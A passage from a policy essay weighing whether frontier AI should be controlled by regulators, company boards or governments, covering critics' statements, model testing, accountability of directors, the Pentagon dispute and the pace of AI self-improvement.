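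Some of Anthropic's critics think regulating the AI race is not enough. The day before the listing, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and others signed a "MisAnthropic Statement" accusing the company of a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". Nate Soares, another signatory, leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international agreement to put AI chips in declared facilities and monitor their use. Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, which is hostile to both sides, objects that Anthropic and its critics would each hand power to a central authority. Its tone is unfair, but a treaty strict enough to stop a secret project would need very powerful inspectors, and somebody would have to restrain them.

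### What would change a reasonable person's mind

Much of the disagreement is about facts, including who knows most. Companies know their own models best, but OpenAI admits that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its competitors follow similar standards. A government could gather information from all of them. The UK AI Security Institute's report on Claude Mythos 5 suggests that official testers can find real problems, but the Pentagon had no evidence for its fear that Anthropic could disable Claude. The case for a regulator would become much stronger if public testers regularly found dangers that developers had missed, as would the case for directors if OpenAI's committee hired its own engineers and they found those dangers.

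It looks easier to judge who can be removed. Voters can replace a president, while outsiders cannot replace Anthropic's trustees or Musk. Still, an election every four years is a slow remedy if the dangerous period lasts months. Investors and staff forced out three OpenAI directors in 2023, but they had money at stake. Directors losing their seats for ignoring a safety problem would be better evidence that someone can hold them to their mission, but that has not happened yet.

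The events of 2026 support keeping the companies private as a check on unlawful orders. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon, sue it and win part of the case because it was a separate organisation with its own lawyers and income. The head of a government project who refused would lose the job. The check is limited, since Anthropic's competitors accepted the terms it had rejected, and a founder who gave an unlawful order would face fewer obstacles than a general. Someone worried about coups could reasonably accept more state control if independent inspectors had shown that the government's models refuse illegal orders from anyone, including the president. The D.C. Circuit's ruling may discourage suppliers from building such models, because a company cannot easily train a model to refuse only the orders that a court would later find illegal.

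Speed matters most to people who expect AI to start improving itself. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares politics to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Christiano thinks that within six months of fully automating AI research, the field could make more progress in algorithms than it has in nearly a decade. Aschenbrenner concludes that ordinary regulation could not keep up and that the period would be more like fighting a war.

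Governments can act fast, as the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic showed in June 2026. A law passed in advance could give a regulator the same speed, with published standards and a right of appeal. That would remove much of the reason for handing emergency control to a president or a chief executive. How much AI research the models do without people will indicate how long legislators have to write that law. They have time to write it carefully if progress stays gradual, but if progress accelerates sharply first, whoever already holds the power will decide. The argument for giving a few people quick command will then be most persuasive when the danger of their misusing it is greatest.
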